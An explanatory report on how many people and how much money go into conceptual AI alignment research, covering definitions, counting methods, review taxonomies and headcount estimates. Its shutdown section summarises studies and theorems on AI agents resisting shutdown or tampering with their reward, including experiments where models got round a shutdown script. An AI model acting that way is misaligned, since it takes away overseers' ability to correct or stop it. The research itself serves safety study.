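# How many people and how much money go into conceptual alignment research, and how this has changed

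## What is conceptual alignment research, and why do people count it?

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems whose aims match what people want from them. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines a misaligned system as one that aims to do things people do not want, and the alignment problem as finding a technical way to prevent that. Developers now steer their models largely by having people rate answers and then training the models towards the better-rated ones. This depends on raters telling good answers from bad ones, which they may be unable to do when a system writes plans or code that nobody can check. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes preventing misuse, testing for dangerous abilities and containing systems that nobody trusts. Most published counts cover that wider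 field.

Conceptual alignment research is alignment work whose main product is a definition, an argument, a formal model or a proof. Empirical alignment research trains, tests or examines the internals of existing AI models. The 80,000 Hours guide, which calls conceptual work "theoretical", treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and reviewers disagree about where to divide it. A researcher at the conceptual end might work out a property that a safe system should have, then look for an algorithm that has it or a way to check whether a given system does. These researchers spend much of their time on theorems and mathematical frameworks, often about systems that do not exist yet. Researchers at the empirical end spend their time programming, and they study this year's models or next year's.

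### Shutdown as an example

Researchers of both kinds have studied whether an AI agent will let people switch it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem that Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. The theorem concerns an agent with an off-button. If the agent leaves the button alone, somebody will press it with probability g. The agent can also act to lower that probability to f or raise it to h. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences and choices, including that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome and that it cares only about what follows from meddling with the button, not about the meddling itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself.

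An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and being switched off at 2, and its chance of being switched off is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone (g), 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press (f) and 0.9 if it tries to cause one (h). Leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average, trying to prevent a press 9.2, and trying to cause one 2.8. If the two values are swapped, the order reverses. Only an agent with no preference between the two outcomes has no reason to interfere. Thornley needed no trained model to show this, so critics of the theorem dispute its premises and its use. Thorstad replies that the theorem needs substantial further assumptions before it supports fears of a catastrophe, and he points out that some natural answers to Thornley deny that the agent is indifferent to its own interference.

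A second conceptual example is an impossibility proof. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed conditions for a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that tolerates correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, for instance, and does not manipulate them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five conditions across a certain class of environments, if the agent simply maximises the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. In these environments, shutting down brings zero reward from then on, so an agent that expects any reward from continuing would lose that reward by shutting down. The agent can also tamper with its own reward, fixing it at more than twice the highest value it could otherwise get, so tampering gives it a higher total than doing its task if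 later rewards count for enough.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is an empirical test of whether existing models stop when told to. The researchers cut off records of AI agents working on programming tasks at various points, inserted a request to shut down and let a model respond. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. The 63,000 trials covered every combination of seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption. Depending on the set of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases overall. The highest failure rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and that model's rate rose to 47.5% in a smaller run without the signature check.

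Thorstad also summarises an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Unlike Thornley's theorem, findings of this sort can change with one sentence in the prompt or with the next model, but the theorem may turn out not to describe any system that anyone builds.

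Thornley also co-wrote *ShutdownMod*, which makes him awkward to count. Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), an early statement of the distinction, meant it to divide research, not researchers. Counting people still requires dividing the researchers, by their main occupation or by their hours. Shimi thought that applied work, roughly what this report calls empirical work, had already "completely dwarfed" conceptual work in researchers, publications and prestige, but he gave no figures. He attributed the gap to applied work fitting inside machine learning and using skills that universities teach, while newcomers to conceptual work mostly had to teach themselves from an online forum.

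### Who uses the counts

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from wanting to know how neglected the field is. If extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, the tenth person to work on it adds more than the thousandth, so donors and researchers should look for important problems that few others work on. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), applies this idea to individual grants. The research training programme MATS says on its page *Coefficient Giving* that placements with the funder's technical safety team include writing assessments of a possible project's importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring).

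Coefficient Giving also uses the idea to recruit other donors, comparing amounts of money instead of numbers of people. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate change drew about 20 times as much philanthropy in 2023 as AI safety did in 2024. A year later, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) still gave the goal as progress on "the most important and neglected problems". A donor who believed that conceptual research in particular had lost most of its researchers would have a reason to fund it, so the count can affect the size of the field.

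Career advice cites these numbers to encourage people to work on AI safety. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile that 80,000 Hours published in 2022, estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on the problem, and used this to help argue that it might be the most pressing problem in the world. *Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research*, an appeal to members of the effective altruism movement, used an estimate of 100 to 200 people doing technical research full time. *Loss of control*, a more recent 80,000 Hours profile, raises the estimate to perhaps a few thousand people working on major AI risks of all kinds. It still considers the problem neglected, because a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

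If few people do conceptual work, someone who joins them would make a larger difference. But 80,000 Hours warns that there are fewer jobs on the theoretical side, especially for people who would carry out research without leading it, and that most of those jobs are probably in universities.

Other writers argue that too few people work on the problem. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, compared about 300 alignment researchers with about 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. Both figures were rough. He took the 300 from someone else's estimate of full-time researchers in technical AI safety, which he found plausible "if we're counting generously", but he called them alignment researchers. He extrapolated the 100,000 from the 30,000 people who had attended one large conference.

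None of this weakened his argument much, because even if either figure were wrong by a factor of three, there would still be at least a hundred machine-learning researchers for each one in alignment. Errors of that size would undermine a claim that conceptual research has shrunk. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists several organisations under agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and goals are, and each had the equivalent of one to ten full-time staff. In a field that small, miscounting twenty people could make growth look like decline.

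Aschenbrenner did not want more conceptual work either. He complained that many of the 300 were doing theory with little connection to real models, and he doubted that abstract work on decision theory would ever solve the problem. Nguyen and Barnett (2026) described the shortage differently, arguing in *PSA* that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. They listed the Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit known for theoretical work), probably one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The two sides disagreed more about whether improving present-day models counts than about who was working where, and a better census would not have settled that question.

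### Headcount, FTE and money

A headcount is the number of people, however many hours each works. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person working full time, or several part-time people whose hours add up to that. A group with one full-time researcher, two half-time researchers and five academics who each contribute one day a week has a headcount of eight but only three FTE. If the academics leave and one of the half-time researchers goes full time, the headcount falls to three, while the FTE falls only to two and a half. Conceptual research has many part-time and independent contributors, so the choice of unit matters more here than it would for a company laboratory.

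Grant money, which funders give to organisations and individuals for the work, is a poor measure of how many people do it. The same sum can pay for salaries or for computing, and research that a company funds from its own budget isn't counted as a grant. Yearly totals also depend on how multi-year grants are recorded. Coefficient Giving reports a renewal of $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Recording the grant by its commitment date would add $68 million to one year's total, while spreading it evenly would add about $23 million to each of three.

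Conceptual alignment research can decline in absolute terms, meaning fewer people or less money than before, or in relative terms, meaning a smaller share of the field's people or money. For example, if 50 of 200 researchers did conceptual work in one year and 60 of 1,000 did some years later (the figures are invented), the group would have grown by a fifth while its share fell from 25% to 6%. Someone could then correctly say that the field had turned away from conceptual work, even though more people were doing it.

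### Where the figures come from

No statistical office or professional body keeps figures on alignment researchers, let alone conceptual ones. Every number comes either from public information about people and organisations or from asking people.

The most common method is to list organisations and estimate the size of each. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work for about 70 technical organisations, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" for each. A reader soon noticed that one organisation appeared twice. Such lists easily miss people who don't belong to an organisation, and McAleese conceded that they may also miss company staff who work on safety some of the time.

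Reviews by research agenda start from the work instead, grouping projects that share aims and methods. The main series is the yearly Shallow Review. For the latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Some of their staffing estimates are wide, such as 10 to 50 FTE for research on removing dangerous knowledge from trained models. They acknowledge that they mostly catch work that is already clear enough to write a paper about. The review therefore probably undercounts conceptual research more than empirical research, because a conceptual project can remain in notes and conversation for a long time.

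Publication counts have a related weakness. Shimi observed in 2021 that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment research, so a count of conference papers would have missed most of it. A useful count has to include forum posts as well. Surveys can reach people who have no public record of their work, but only if they hear about the survey and choose to answer. A group's staff page lists its current members but rarely their hours, and counting members in earlier years requires an archived copy.

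Grant databases list exact sums, but they have gaps. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that channels money to AI safety projects, warns that its own totals are often best guesses and that some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. It also points out that Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving describes that grant as its largest ever for AI safety.

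## Which work should count as conceptual?

Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA* on 12 June 2026 under the title "Almost nobody is working on alignment". They later changed the title to say that almost nobody is "directly working on superintelligent alignment", and admitted that the first version was needlessly provocative. They wrote the post quickly, after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community works on that problem. They didn't accuse anyone of a mistake, and pointed out that neither of them works on alignment.

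*PSA* classes most AI safety work as indirect, including measuring what models can do, assessing risks, policy, and AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI could do if it were misaligned. It is unsure about the study of misalignment, which it says might partly count, and about "production alignment", the work of making current models behave well, because some of that work might carry over to stronger systems. *PSA* takes no firm view on where the line should go and says it hardly matters for its message, but where the line goes greatly affects a count of people and money.

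Paul Christiano, whose ideas the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is pursuing, apparently wrote the reply that put direct alignment work at a few hundred people; another commenter credits him with its argument. He counted people who study how to supervise models on hard tasks, how training generalises to new situations, what goes on inside networks and how models misbehave under deliberate attack. He thought it a stretch to say that people improving these methods don't work on alignment, even if some of the methods stop working as models become more capable.

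The estimate depends heavily on whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, counts as conceptual. Arb Research estimates that one branch of it, the reverse engineering of networks, has 100 to 200 full-time equivalents (FTE). Including that branch alone raises the total from "almost nobody" to near Christiano's figure.

Christiano also agreed with much of what Nguyen and Barnett had written. He thought much more investment had gone into gradual improvements than into methods that would scale indefinitely, partly because more people now hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and work out the rest along the way. He believed that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism movement all underrate foundational work. Both sides thought this kind of work has a small share of the field. But their exchange is informed opinion about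 2026, and it can't establish a decline because neither side gave a figure for any earlier year.

Other commenters criticized the list of groups. One asked why it counted ARC's staff, whose project is an ambitious and speculative form of interpretability, but not people who extend existing interpretability methods. The same commenter suspected that any contact with frontier models disqualified a person. Another offered a charitable reading without fully endorsing it. On this reading, what works on today's models reveals little about superintelligence, and people who set out to align today's models drift towards techniques that work only because the models are weak. Several people named missing groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long associated with agent foundations, and teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

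Another commenter wanted to separate alignment from "meta-alignment", meaning work that should help somebody align AI later but isn't itself a plan for doing so. This commenter placed most of the work at Redwood Research, Truthful AI and Anthropic under meta-alignment, and thought the field had quietly shifted towards it. Most of the thread didn't discuss trends, and this commenter gave no numbers for the shift.

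### Method, target, ambition and product

Whether research is conceptual or empirical depends on its method. Nguyen and Barnett instead asked whether researchers are trying to align superintelligence or the models of this year and next. Plenty of experimental work is aimed at aligning superintelligence. In weak-to-strong generalisation, for example, researchers have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system cleverer than they are, and look for the point at which the supervision fails.

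Alignment work also varies in ambition, but ambitious work isn't necessarily conceptual. One commenter asked whether the post meant techniques that should hold at any level of capability, or only techniques good enough for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help to align their successors. The second goal may be much easier. For some agendas, Arb Research's reviewers record how difficult a version of the alignment problem the work is meant to address, from optimistic to worst case. They class AI control as worst-case research because it assumes that the model is actively working against its overseers, but they describe its approach as engineering and the study of behaviour.

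Research isn't conceptual just because it doesn't end in something that other people can read and a reviewer can list. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) acknowledges that counting by agenda leaves out exploratory research, "anything which doesn't have a manifesto", but an unpublished experiment inside a company is just as hard to find as an unpublished argument.

Some people in the June thread also treated theory as an alternative to studying language models. One thought that theoretical alignment was in a slump because it was hard to see where it fits. This commenter recalled that five years earlier, people had assumed human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, and had hoped the same insights would show how to steer it. In this account, developers then reached human-level AI through computing power, data and trial and error. A defender of ARC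 answered that its researchers intend to apply their methods to language models, and that many theorists had long believed such models could scale to human-level AI. Proving theorems about the networks people train today is still theoretical work, so a researcher can work on language models and count as conceptual.

### ARC, debate and singular learning theory

ARC's researchers want to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to predict it without running the network repeatedly. People usually estimate how often a network does something by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and counting. Sampling fails for rare events. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. Arb Research describes ARC's current goal as a method based on reasoning about the network that is certifiably at least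 as accurate as sampling. Given a distribution of inputs, the method would predict properties of the distribution of outputs. If it worked for behaviour that matters to safety, developers could certify a model against its worst cases.

This work is conceptual by method, since it consists mainly of formal definitions, conjectures and proofs. But it is about the kind of network that people already train, which is how a commenter could call it interpretability. The 2024 reviewers had also described it as interpretability plus formal verification, but they filed it under "Theory", as did the 2025 reviewers.

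Debate is harder to classify because it involves both theory and experiments. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge decides which has the better case. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones, so that a judge could get reliable answers from untrusted debaters. Some researchers design the rules and try to prove that honest arguments win under them, while others have language models debate and measure whether judges become more accurate. Arb Research's list of debate outputs from 2025 includes a new protocol, a series of posts by government researchers, a sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), and two experimental papers.

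The test of ambition doesn't settle whether debate is conceptual. The reviewers mark it as worst-case research, but a commenter on *PSA* called it "clearly not indefinitely scalable" and objected that it only generates rewards for training, which can't align a model without further assumptions or another technique. On that view, Google DeepMind's debate researchers belonged on the list no more than anyone else who improves training methods. Debate is conceptual by a small margin, because more of the listed work consists of protocols and arguments than of experiments.

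Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Researchers at Timaeus use it to find the moments in training when new structure forms inside a network. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, they build an idealised model of a network, derive predictions from it, take the corresponding measurements on real networks and try to interpret the results. They hope to notice a dangerous ability or value while it is forming, because intervening after training may be hopeless.

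Observers classify Timaeus differently. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, calls it an "alignment theory startup". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes related questions in its Alignment Project, such as how theory could help developers build training methods that favour helpful behaviour over deception. The 2024 and 2025 reviews both list the Timaeus agenda with the study of trained models. The 2025 description begins with building tools to detect changes during training, which makes the agenda mainly empirical, however mathematical the tools are. A few of the agenda's papers, such as *Programs as Singularities*, are purely theoretical and would count as conceptual if papers were classified individually.

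### Labelling organisations, grants, agendas, papers or people

Giving each organisation one label works for ARC but not for Sequent, which Nguyen and Barnett included as a probable case a day after its launch. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus founded Sequent, which describes its plan as "a portfolio of theory and empirics bets". Ideally, a theoretical proof would show that a superintelligence was safe before anyone built it, but Sequent expects to settle for much less. Labelling Sequent "theory" would count its experimenters as theorists, and labelling it "empirical" would leave out a large new investment in theory.

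The organisation has since renamed itself Resolution, and its funding raises the same difficulty. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for alignment research elsewhere and for shared infrastructure. This breakdown doesn't separate theory from experiments, so giving the grant a single label puts the full $160 million in one category.

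Funding can also be labelled differently from the work it supports. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists ARIA, a British research funding agency, among the funders of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. According to a footnote, the support is indirect because Kosoy receives it for work on "guaranteed-safe AI", which the review lists as a separate agenda.

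The reviewers count by agenda, which they called "an odd unit" in 2024. An agenda can span several teams, and a researcher can belong to several agendas. *Methodology*, the 2025 review's account of its own procedure, says that "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may hold an agenda together instead of shared methods or aims. Agendas also differ greatly in size. The entry on tiling agents, the study of whether an AI that rewrites itself will keep its goals, lists one researcher, Abram Demski. The entry on iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models through their outputs, covers more than 500 FTE.

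Adding up the people listed under each agenda can count the same person twice. Demski also appears under agent foundations, and Benjamin Hilton of UK AISI appears under both debate and "asymptotic guarantees", a theory agenda. Papers can be counted more than once too, since the review lists the safety case for debate in three places. A count of papers also gives more weight to people who publish many short pieces, because the review's lists mix blog posts with long technical papers. Giving each person one label avoids the double counting, but it means choosing a single label for people such as Michael Cohen, who is listed under both reinforcement learning safety and the theory of how future AI will behave.

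Even so, the agenda is the most useful unit for a first count, because the reviewers have estimated the staff of most agendas and nobody has sorted several years of researchers or papers one by one.

### How the review's categories changed between 2024 and 2025

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has six top-level categories: understanding existing models, controlling them, safety by design, making AI solve the problem, theory, and miscellaneous. The 2025 edition replaces the split between understanding and control with one between white-box research, which looks inside models, and black-box research, which deals with their behaviour. It gives evaluations their own category and adds another, "Multi-agent first", for research that starts from many interacting agents or from society. "Theory" keeps its name but no longer includes much of the work it covered in 2024.

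In 2024 the theory category held fourteen agendas and a short list of papers. *Theory*, the 2025 review's page for the category, lists nine. These totals alone would suggest that theory lost more than a third of its agendas in a year.

Most of the drop from fourteen agendas in 2024 to nine in 2025 comes from refiling. Three of the fourteen concerned cooperation, and much of that research moved to "Multi-agent first", as did work from a fourth, on agents made up of smaller agents. A fifth, shard theory, models an agent as a collection of learned influences. The reviewers already described it in 2024 as having become more experimental, and one of the outputs they listed for it, a training method called gradient routing, appears in 2025 under black-box safety. The sixth used causal models to understand agents. It has no entry of its own in 2025, and papers by its researchers are spread across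 AI control, capability evaluations and multi-agent theory. Without these six, the 2024 list has eight agendas, one fewer than the 2025 list.

Some of this movement may reflect real changes in what people work on. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, had an entry under "Theory" in 2024. In 2025 the reviewers named it under character training, a largely experimental topic. The lists alone don't show whether its staff changed direction or the reviewers noticed a different part of their work.

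Even comparing eight with nine is unreliable. *Methodology* describes the newer agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". The 2024 entry for Alex Altair and a handful of colleagues became a general entry on agent foundations in 2025, with Demski, Sam Eisenstat and others added. Three other theory agendas from 2024 have no entry in 2025 and aren't on the review's list of inactive research. They covered AI that works out its own objective, the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and measuring optimisation. Their researchers may have stopped, or the reviewers may have moved the work under a broader heading.

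The reviewers also spent more time searching, about one hour per entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. The number of links rose from roughly 300 to 800, which they attribute to both the extra searching and growth in the field, without saying how much is due to each.

The reviewers' labels for individual agendas don't reliably identify conceptual work either. In 2024 the reviewers added "maths/philosophy" to an existing list of research approaches, for work that supplies the other approaches with concepts, but they didn't give this label to everything under "Theory". They labelled Kosoy's agenda "cognitive", and they gave "engineering" with a question mark to an agenda on pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent the values of more people. Several of the theory entries for 2025, including agent foundations, have no approach label.

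The reviewers warn that the 2025 taxonomy is specific to its year. To build a usable time series, someone would have to re-sort the earlier entries under one fixed set of definitions.

### Narrow, middle and broad definitions

This report uses three definitions, each containing the one before it, so that the result doesn't depend on a single judgement. The narrow definition covers agent foundations and four closely related agendas, all about what agents, goals and concepts are in general. The middle definition covers the whole 2025 "Theory" category. The broad definition adds nine mainly conceptual agendas from other categories: debate, all three agendas under "Safety by construction", and five of the six under "Multi-agent first".

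| Agenda | What its researchers work on | Narrowest definition that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Formal accounts of agency, optimisation, decisions and abstraction | Narrow |
| Tiling agents | Whether an AI that modifies itself keeps its goals | Narrow |
| High-actuation spaces | Inferring a system's goals whatever hardware or architecture it runs on | Narrow |
| Natural abstractions | How systems learn concepts, and when one system's concepts translate into another's | Narrow |
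| The learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents, human and artificial, and of alignment between them | Narrow |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process would work if it had enough data, training and capacity | Middle |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of neural networks, as at ARC | Middle |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Formal models of how powerful AI will behave, for example whether it seeks power | Middle |
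| Other corrigibility | Obstacles to building AI that accepts correction, and mechanisms for overcoming them | Middle |
| Debate | Getting reliable answers from untrusted AI systems that argue with each other | Broad |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | AI outputs with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification | Broad |
| Scientist AI | Powerful systems that model the world but do not act as agents | Broad |
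| Brain-like AGI safety | How human social instincts work, and whether AI could have something similar | Broad |
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI to good human practices instead of to a separate list of values | Broad |
| Aligning to the social contract | Civic principles as the standard for AI behaviour | Broad |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Game theory for AI systems that interact | Broad |
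| Aligned to who? | Ways of respecting the variety of human values and communities | Broad |
| Aligning what? | Alignment of institutions, cultures and the parts of a single agent | Broad |

Nguyen and Barnett's list doesn't match any of the three definitions. It includes ARC, which the narrowest definition excludes, and debate, which only the broad one includes. Much of the research on social contracts and human values is conceptual by method but would fail their test, because it isn't a direct attempt to align superintelligence.

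Thornley's shutdown theorem falls under the middle definition because the reviewers place his work in behaviour alignment theory. They cross-reference that agenda to agent foundations, and a reader could reasonably move it into the narrow group. The case for leaving it out is that its researchers mostly take a model of an agent as given and ask what that agent would do, whereas agent foundations researchers ask what the right model is.

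Guaranteed-safe AI has the weakest case for being counted as conceptual in the broad group. Its central idea is a formal guarantee, but the outputs that Arb Research lists for 2025 are mostly benchmarks, software tools and a workshop report. Its staffing estimate ranges from 10 to 100 FTE, so this one entry can change a broad total considerably. Debate is a smaller problem, because some of its theorists are already counted under asymptotic guarantees and could be counted twice.

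Some agendas that include a good deal of theory fall outside even the broad definition. Research on reinforcement learning safety, which concerns systems that learn from rewards, combines proofs about reward functions with experiments on trained agents, and the reviewers give only one staffing estimate for both. The sixth multi-agent agenda is mainly about tools and tests. Singular learning theory is excluded for the same reason, so a researcher who moves from Timaeus to a theory post at Resolution would add one to the number of conceptual researchers, perhaps without changing their daily work.

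## How big is AI safety research as a whole, and how was it counted?

Calculating the share of researchers who do conceptual work requires a total for the whole field. Stephen McAleese published the two most detailed totals, in 2022 and 2025. Each comes from a list of organisations and their estimated staff numbers, so readers can check the sums and compare the two lists row by row.

### The 2022 count

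In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese tried to count everyone working full time to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a disaster on that scale) from advanced AI. He left out short-term problems such as bias and self-driving car safety. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers, and measured the total in full-time equivalents (FTE). His technical category explicitly included conceptual research.

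McAleese trusted staff pages most, then people who worked at the organisation, then author counts, and LinkedIn's staff figures least. For DeepMind, he collected the papers it had tagged as safety research and counted their distinct authors. OpenAI had no such tag, so he decided which of its papers were about safety. He gave each estimate lower and upper bounds and a confidence grade. For example, he estimated 15 researchers at Anthropic, with bounds of 5 and 40 and low confidence.

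The technical table lists 197 researchers in 21 named groups and 80 more in a row called "Other". McAleese filled that row by looking up everyone who had posted during a period of about six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and counting those who worked at none of the named groups. They included independent researchers, students and people on training programmes. The table's total was 277, which he rounded to 300.

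He also gave a range of 99 to 558, which he got by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. The true figure would be near either end only if almost every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the same bounds would imply a range of roughly 200 to 375. Neither range accounts for groups McAleese missed, which he acknowledged could make the true figure higher.

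For non-technical work, such as research on policy and governance, he arrived at 86 people, which he rounded to 100. The figure depended heavily on which staff he counted at research centres with broad interests. At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he found 21 research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere. He counted the centre as 5 researchers, then as 4 after a commenter objected. His 2025 table lists 25 researchers there. The centre may have hired some people, but most of the increase probably comes from counting more of its staff as safety researchers.

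The other estimates that McAleese collected in 2022 were mostly lower than his. One then-recent post estimated that there were about 150 full-time technical researchers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated 100 by assuming about ten groups of ten people. McAleese thought 100 was the right order of magnitude for a conservative estimate.

### The 2025 count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) puts the technical field at 70 organisations with 629 FTE. Excluding three that had closed, with 25 FTE between them, the total is 604. McAleese gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE for non-technical work, which brings the whole field to about 1,100 FTE. He used much the same sources as in 2022, but this time he published no bounds or confidence grades.

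His totals don't quite match his tables. The 69 rows of the technical table add up to 629 FTE, but its bottom line still gives 70 organisations and 645 FTE. The non-technical table has 45 organisations and 489 FTE. A reader found Apart Research listed twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. McAleese called this a mistake and promised to delete a row, and the remaining row gives Apart 30. These errors change the totals by only a few per cent.

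The 604 FTE include people who support research but may not do any themselves. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS lists Apart, MATS, Constellation, LISA and PIBBSS among the field-building organisations, which recruit, train or house researchers. McAleese's table gives these five 83 FTE in total. Subtracting all 83 would undercount researchers, since some of these people do research.

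### How the backcast works

McAleese had few figures for earlier years, so he estimated them from current data by assuming that each organisation had had its present number of staff since it was founded. For example, the table lists Google DeepMind with 30 FTE and a founding date of 2010, so it adds 30 FTE to every year from 2010 onwards. He then fitted exponential curves to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025, which gave annual growth of 24% for technical organisations and 21% for technical FTE.

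This method overestimates the field's past size. One commenter remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, while the model had about 50, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Adding up the rows by founding date gives 56 people for that year, more than half of them from Google DeepMind. The model's figures for past years are also well above the estimates other people made closer to the time, several of which McAleese had quoted in 2022.

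| Year | Other estimates of technical researchers | Backcast from the 2025 table |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 (Benjamin Todd, looking back in 2022) | 110 |
| 2020 | About 50 (an article in Vox) | 154 |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 (a presentation) | 264 |
| 2022 | 277 (McAleese's first count) | 386 |

The earlier estimates probably missed people, but the backcast also has obvious errors. For example, it counts 40 FTE at Anthropic in 2021, although McAleese's estimate a year later was 15.

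In the comments he suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one FTE and grew in equal steps to its present size. This gives about 25 FTE for 2015, which fits the commenter's memory, but only about 157 for 2022, far below the 277 that McAleese counted at the time. As he had foreseen, the problem is that some organisations grow quickly and then level off. Redwood Research, for example, began in 2021, had 12 researchers in the 2022 count and has 10 in the latest one.

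The 2022 post made a similar assumption of steady growth, and its fitted curves rose by 14% a year for organisations and 28% for researchers. Assuming that each organisation grew steadily lowers the estimates for the early years, which makes the fitted curve steeper. The change from 28% to 21% therefore doesn't show that the field's growth has slowed.

### Growth between the two counts

An increase from 300 to 604 FTE in three years is 26% a year, or 30% from the unrounded 277. The fitted 21% is an average over fifteen years, based on a single list. That list rises from 386 to 604 over the same three years, only 16% a year, because the backcast leaves out growth within organisations after their founding. The 26% comes from comparing two separate lists, so it includes that growth, but also groups that McAleese missed the first time. Matching the rows of the two tables gives an idea of how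 much growth within organisations and missed groups each contributed.

| Groups | FTE in 2022 count | FTE in 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists and still active | 167 | 223 |
| Founded by 2022 but only on the 2025 list | – | 143 |
| New since 2022 | – | 238 |
| Closed or no longer listed | 30 | – |
| "Other" | 80 | – |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

Groups on both lists grew by a third, or about 10% a year. Organisations founded since 2022 contributed most of the increase, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with 50 FTE, the testing organisation METR with 31 and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29.

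Part of the apparent growth comes from better coverage. Twenty groups with 143 FTE, including MATS, Constellation and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, already existed in 2022 according to the table's founding dates, but had no row among the technical organisations then. Many were probably smaller at the time, and McAleese had counted some of their people under "Other".

Dropping the "Other" row has the opposite effect, making growth look slower. The 2025 table has rows for two individuals, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but leaves out dozens of other independent researchers and students. If there were still 80 of them, the 2025 total would be 684. Growth since 2022 would then be about 18% a year if the twenty missing groups were already their present size in 2022, and about 35% if they had no staff then.

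A commenter suggested that safety research was growing more slowly than research on making AI more capable, comparing McAleese's 21% growth rate for safety with 30% to 40% for capabilities. That may be true, but the plausible range for safety's growth rate is too wide to confirm it.

### How many people are missing?

Another commenter pointed out that McAleese kept revising his estimates upward. His 2022 model showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his new one showed more than 100. If each new count includes people who had been in the field for years but were missed before, the latest one must be missing people too. Based on the past revisions, the commenter thought the real number might be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTE.

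McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed the model, which raises the early figures without any new people. The new model accounts for nearly all of the increase for 2016, since all but 4 of the 108 FTE in that year's backcast belong to organisations that were already on the 2022 list. The twenty groups missing from that list are better evidence of an undercount. They now have 143 FTE, which is 52% of the 277 he counted in 2022. This is a high estimate of what he missed because it uses their present size. An undercount of 50% today is plausible on this evidence, but 100% has little support.

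People inside the big AI companies are especially easy to miss in a count. The 2025 table gives Anthropic 40 FTE, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. One commenter was surprised that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were so small, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. McAleese explained that he had estimated the size of these teams from their research agendas and publications, and had counted only people working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that his estimates might be too low, since both companies had grown quickly.

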